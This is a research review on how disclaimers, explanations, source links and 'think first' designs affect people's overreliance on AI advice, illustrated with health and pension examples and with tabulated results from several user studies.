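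Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at about 3.3 out of 5 on average, and its position made no significant difference. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question was a poor measure of what disclaimers do. Trust averaged 3.85 for the finance paragraphs and 4.15 for the medical ones. The text differed for each topic, and the paragraphs gave general information rather than a chatbot's answers to a saver's questions, so these results are weak evidence of how a disclaimer would affect someone using AI to plan a pension.

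A disclaimer can make a system seem more trustworthy. One of Todkar's participants said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Before LLM chatbots became common, a participant in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* liked a medical assistant's disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer". Most participants in that study, however, said disclaimers reminded them to be careful, and another found the advice more credible without a disclaimer.

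### What the law requires

Current rules mostly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, not how accurate it is. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Article 14 requires human oversight, but only of systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*, the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as robot-assisted surgical devices. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to disclose this and explain how to reach a human (ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers' AI-Generated Patient Communications*). The rule exempts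 messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, and it doesn't cover a patient who consults ChatGPT at home. New York's legislature passed a broader bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, calling it "one-size-fits-all" and saying it might violate free-speech protections because it also covered artistic content (Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

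## Explanations, sources and prompts to think first

The risk cards in the previous section lowered trust without showing people which answers to doubt. Explanations could help people spot those answers. If a chatbot says chest pain is indigestion because it began after a meal, a patient who hasn't eaten all day can see that the explanation is wrong. Researchers hoped that people would accept advice with sound reasons and reject advice whose reasons made no sense.

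In early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people using it. The explanations could have improved people's decisions just by making them follow the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law school admission questions. Those who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer.

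Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlighted words as well. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. On book reviews, though, highlighting the words behind the AI's recommendation raised accuracy by five percentage points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy.

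The law questions suggest why explanations can mislead. The researchers wrote a plausible argument for every answer the AI recommended, including the wrong ones. LLMs also tend to give plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and a reader may not look for the flaw. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. But explanations don't always increase reliance. A short rationale made no clear difference to how closely the Korean savers followed a portfolio recommendation.

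### Explanations that make checking easier

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if:

chance the AI is wrong × benefit of catching the mistake > cost of checking

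The chatbot in the opening example is wrong about pension tax 30% of the time. If a mistake would cost the saver £200, a check that always catches mistakes is worth £60 to her. She should spend five minutes on the government's website, but she shouldn't pay an adviser £150. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Reading an argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so it saves people little work.

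Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea by asking 340 people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its route as a highlighted line, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The line made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which measured 50 squares by 50, because following a line is far easier than searching a maze that size. In further experiments, overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to check and when right answers paid more.

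The maze is a favourable case because anyone who followed the line could see every mistake. When a chatbot explains why a headache is harmless, someone without medical training may not see a mistake. Mistakes can be easier to see when the chatbot explains a calculation. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested links from a chatbot's claims about data to the steps and results of its analysis. Wrong claims seemed less accurate to people who had these links than to people who had computer code or no explanation. Right claims seemed more accurate with the links than with no explanation. The experiments did not measure whether people acted on the claims.

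### Sources and contradictions in LLM answers

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions in August 2024, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers prepared answers with GPT-4o and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and presented them as coming from a fictional LLM. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but agreed not to search the internet themselves.

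| What came with the answer | Agreed when the LLM was right | Agreed when the LLM was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With no explanation or sources, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources made people's reliance more appropriate, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

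Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the LLM is right. If people's rates of agreement didn't change with the LLM's accuracy, they would get more answers right with sources alone only when the LLM was right less than about 57% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would get about 77% right with sources and an explanation, and 71% with sources alone. But the explanation would also make them more likely to accept the 5% of answers that were wrong.

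Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who click may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even 37% is low, given that the researchers judged the sources relevant and mostly accurate. Sources also made people more confident when the LLM was wrong, raising their average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 for answers without an explanation.

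Contradictions in an explanation were another useful clue that the answer was wrong. The LLM's wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation had no contradictions and 69.7% of the time when it did, so most still accepted answers they could have disproved from the text. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions.

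Real sources are often worse than the ones in this experiment. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI summaries Google shows above its search results for 3,611 health questions. The cited pages often gave poor support for the summaries' statements, especially on more complex questions. About a fifth of the summaries included inaccurate or misleading information. A patient who sees a link and doesn't open it may gain confidence from a page that doesn't support the claim. Doctors may do the same, since *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns that a displayed citation can replace scrutiny.

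In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested sources and confidence displays on a much larger scale, showing 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The displays had small effects on how people rated the chatbot, and these disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever display they saw. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether sources would help a patient decide what to do.

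### A disclaimer, highlighting or a missing answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three changes to GPT-4o's advice: adding a reminder to verify the information, highlighting words the model had generated with low confidence, and giving the reasoning without the answer. The 400 participants answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw the advice and answered again. The table shows how often they switched to the model's answer on the admission questions when it differed from their own.

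| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Without the answer | 58% | 37% |

Leaving out the answer made people follow wrong advice less, and so did highlighting. Both also seem to have made people follow right advice less, though on the law questions this could be due to chance. The drop in following right advice was clearer with the jars, where people without the answer had to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful, and from 91% to 67% when it was helpful.

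The evidence for the disclaimer is weak, although it looks best in the table. Its effect on the balance between right and wrong advice (*p* = 0.04) was found in one of about three dozen comparisons, was based on only two questions and didn't recur with the jars. Users also found all three versions less helpful than ordinary advice.

None of the changes made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Participants got only 36% of the law questions right before seeing any advice, so many who rejected wrong advice kept their own wrong answer.

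### Making people think first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) separates remedies that help people understand how reliable an AI is from those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. *Cognitive forcing*, an example of the second kind, interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of it with 199 people. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI recommended a swap and was right 75% of the time. In the three forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation at once, or had no AI. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove.

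| Design | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, 48% of answers in the forcing designs followed it, compared with 64% when the advice appeared at once. The three forcing designs did about equally well. But people using them still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI, and forcing did not significantly raise accuracy overall. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, which cancelled out the gain. With a more accurate AI, the same design could lower average accuracy, although it might still be worth using where a wrong answer is dangerous.

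Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but both differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people did best on the cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system least. They interpret this as a trade-off between designs that work and designs that people like. The pattern could also arise because people who notice mistakes give the system lower ratings.

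The benefits may depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking (*need for cognition*). Among the half of participants with higher scores on this trait, forcing reduced agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the higher-scoring group clearly improved on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. The higher-scoring group also trusted the forcing designs less than the simpler ones, while the other group's trust did not change.

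### Confidence in oneself

Answering first helps only if people can judge when their own answer is good enough to keep. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 128 people to predict strangers' incomes without AI and to say how confident they were. They classed 90.6% as overconfident, using a cut-off derived from the same data, and 0.8% as underconfident.

In a second study, 159 people each made 20 predictions and received feedback on whether they were overconfident. They then made 20 more predictions, either alone, with AI advice after a first answer, or with AI help adapted to their confidence. The feedback by itself did not improve later accuracy or make people's confidence match it better. Both kinds of AI help improved accuracy, but only advice after a first answer also made confidence match accuracy better.

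However, Cau and Spano attribute these gains to people copying the AI's answers and confidence rather than checking them critically. People who copy an AI's confidence will be well calibrated only if the AI is. Experience with AI advice may not correct the problem either. On the law questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the right choice.

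### Checks that don't need expertise

A patient or saver who can't judge a whole answer can often check part of it. Looking up a source works best for general facts, such as a tax allowance or the warning signs of a serious headache. She should open the cited page and find the claim, or go straight to a health service or government website. *Does the Citation Matter?* found that Google's ordinary results leaned more towards academic and government sites than its AI summaries did. A page can confirm that a sudden headache is a warning sign, but not that her own headache is harmless.

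A saver can also check a chatbot's arithmetic. Suppose it says that she can take a quarter of her £120,000 pension tax-free, and that this comes to £36,000. She can use a calculator to find that a quarter is £30,000, but she needs to look up separately whether a quarter is the right share. Similarly, a parent can multiply a medicine's dose per kilogram by a child's weight, but should take the dose per kilogram from the leaflet, not the chatbot.

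A user can get a second opinion on the parts of an answer that she can't look up or calculate, provided that opinion is independent. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, then had them retry the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. People changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet overreliance persisted. Some used the chatbot itself to verify information.

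A person with relevant training is usually a more independent check, but asking one can be awkward as well as expensive. Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026). The students trusted their teachers more than AI but often asked the AI because it wouldn't judge them. Patients with embarrassing symptoms and people with debts may feel the same. A chatbot could help by drafting their question for a pharmacist or an adviser. A patient with chest pain should skip the other checks and call an emergency line.
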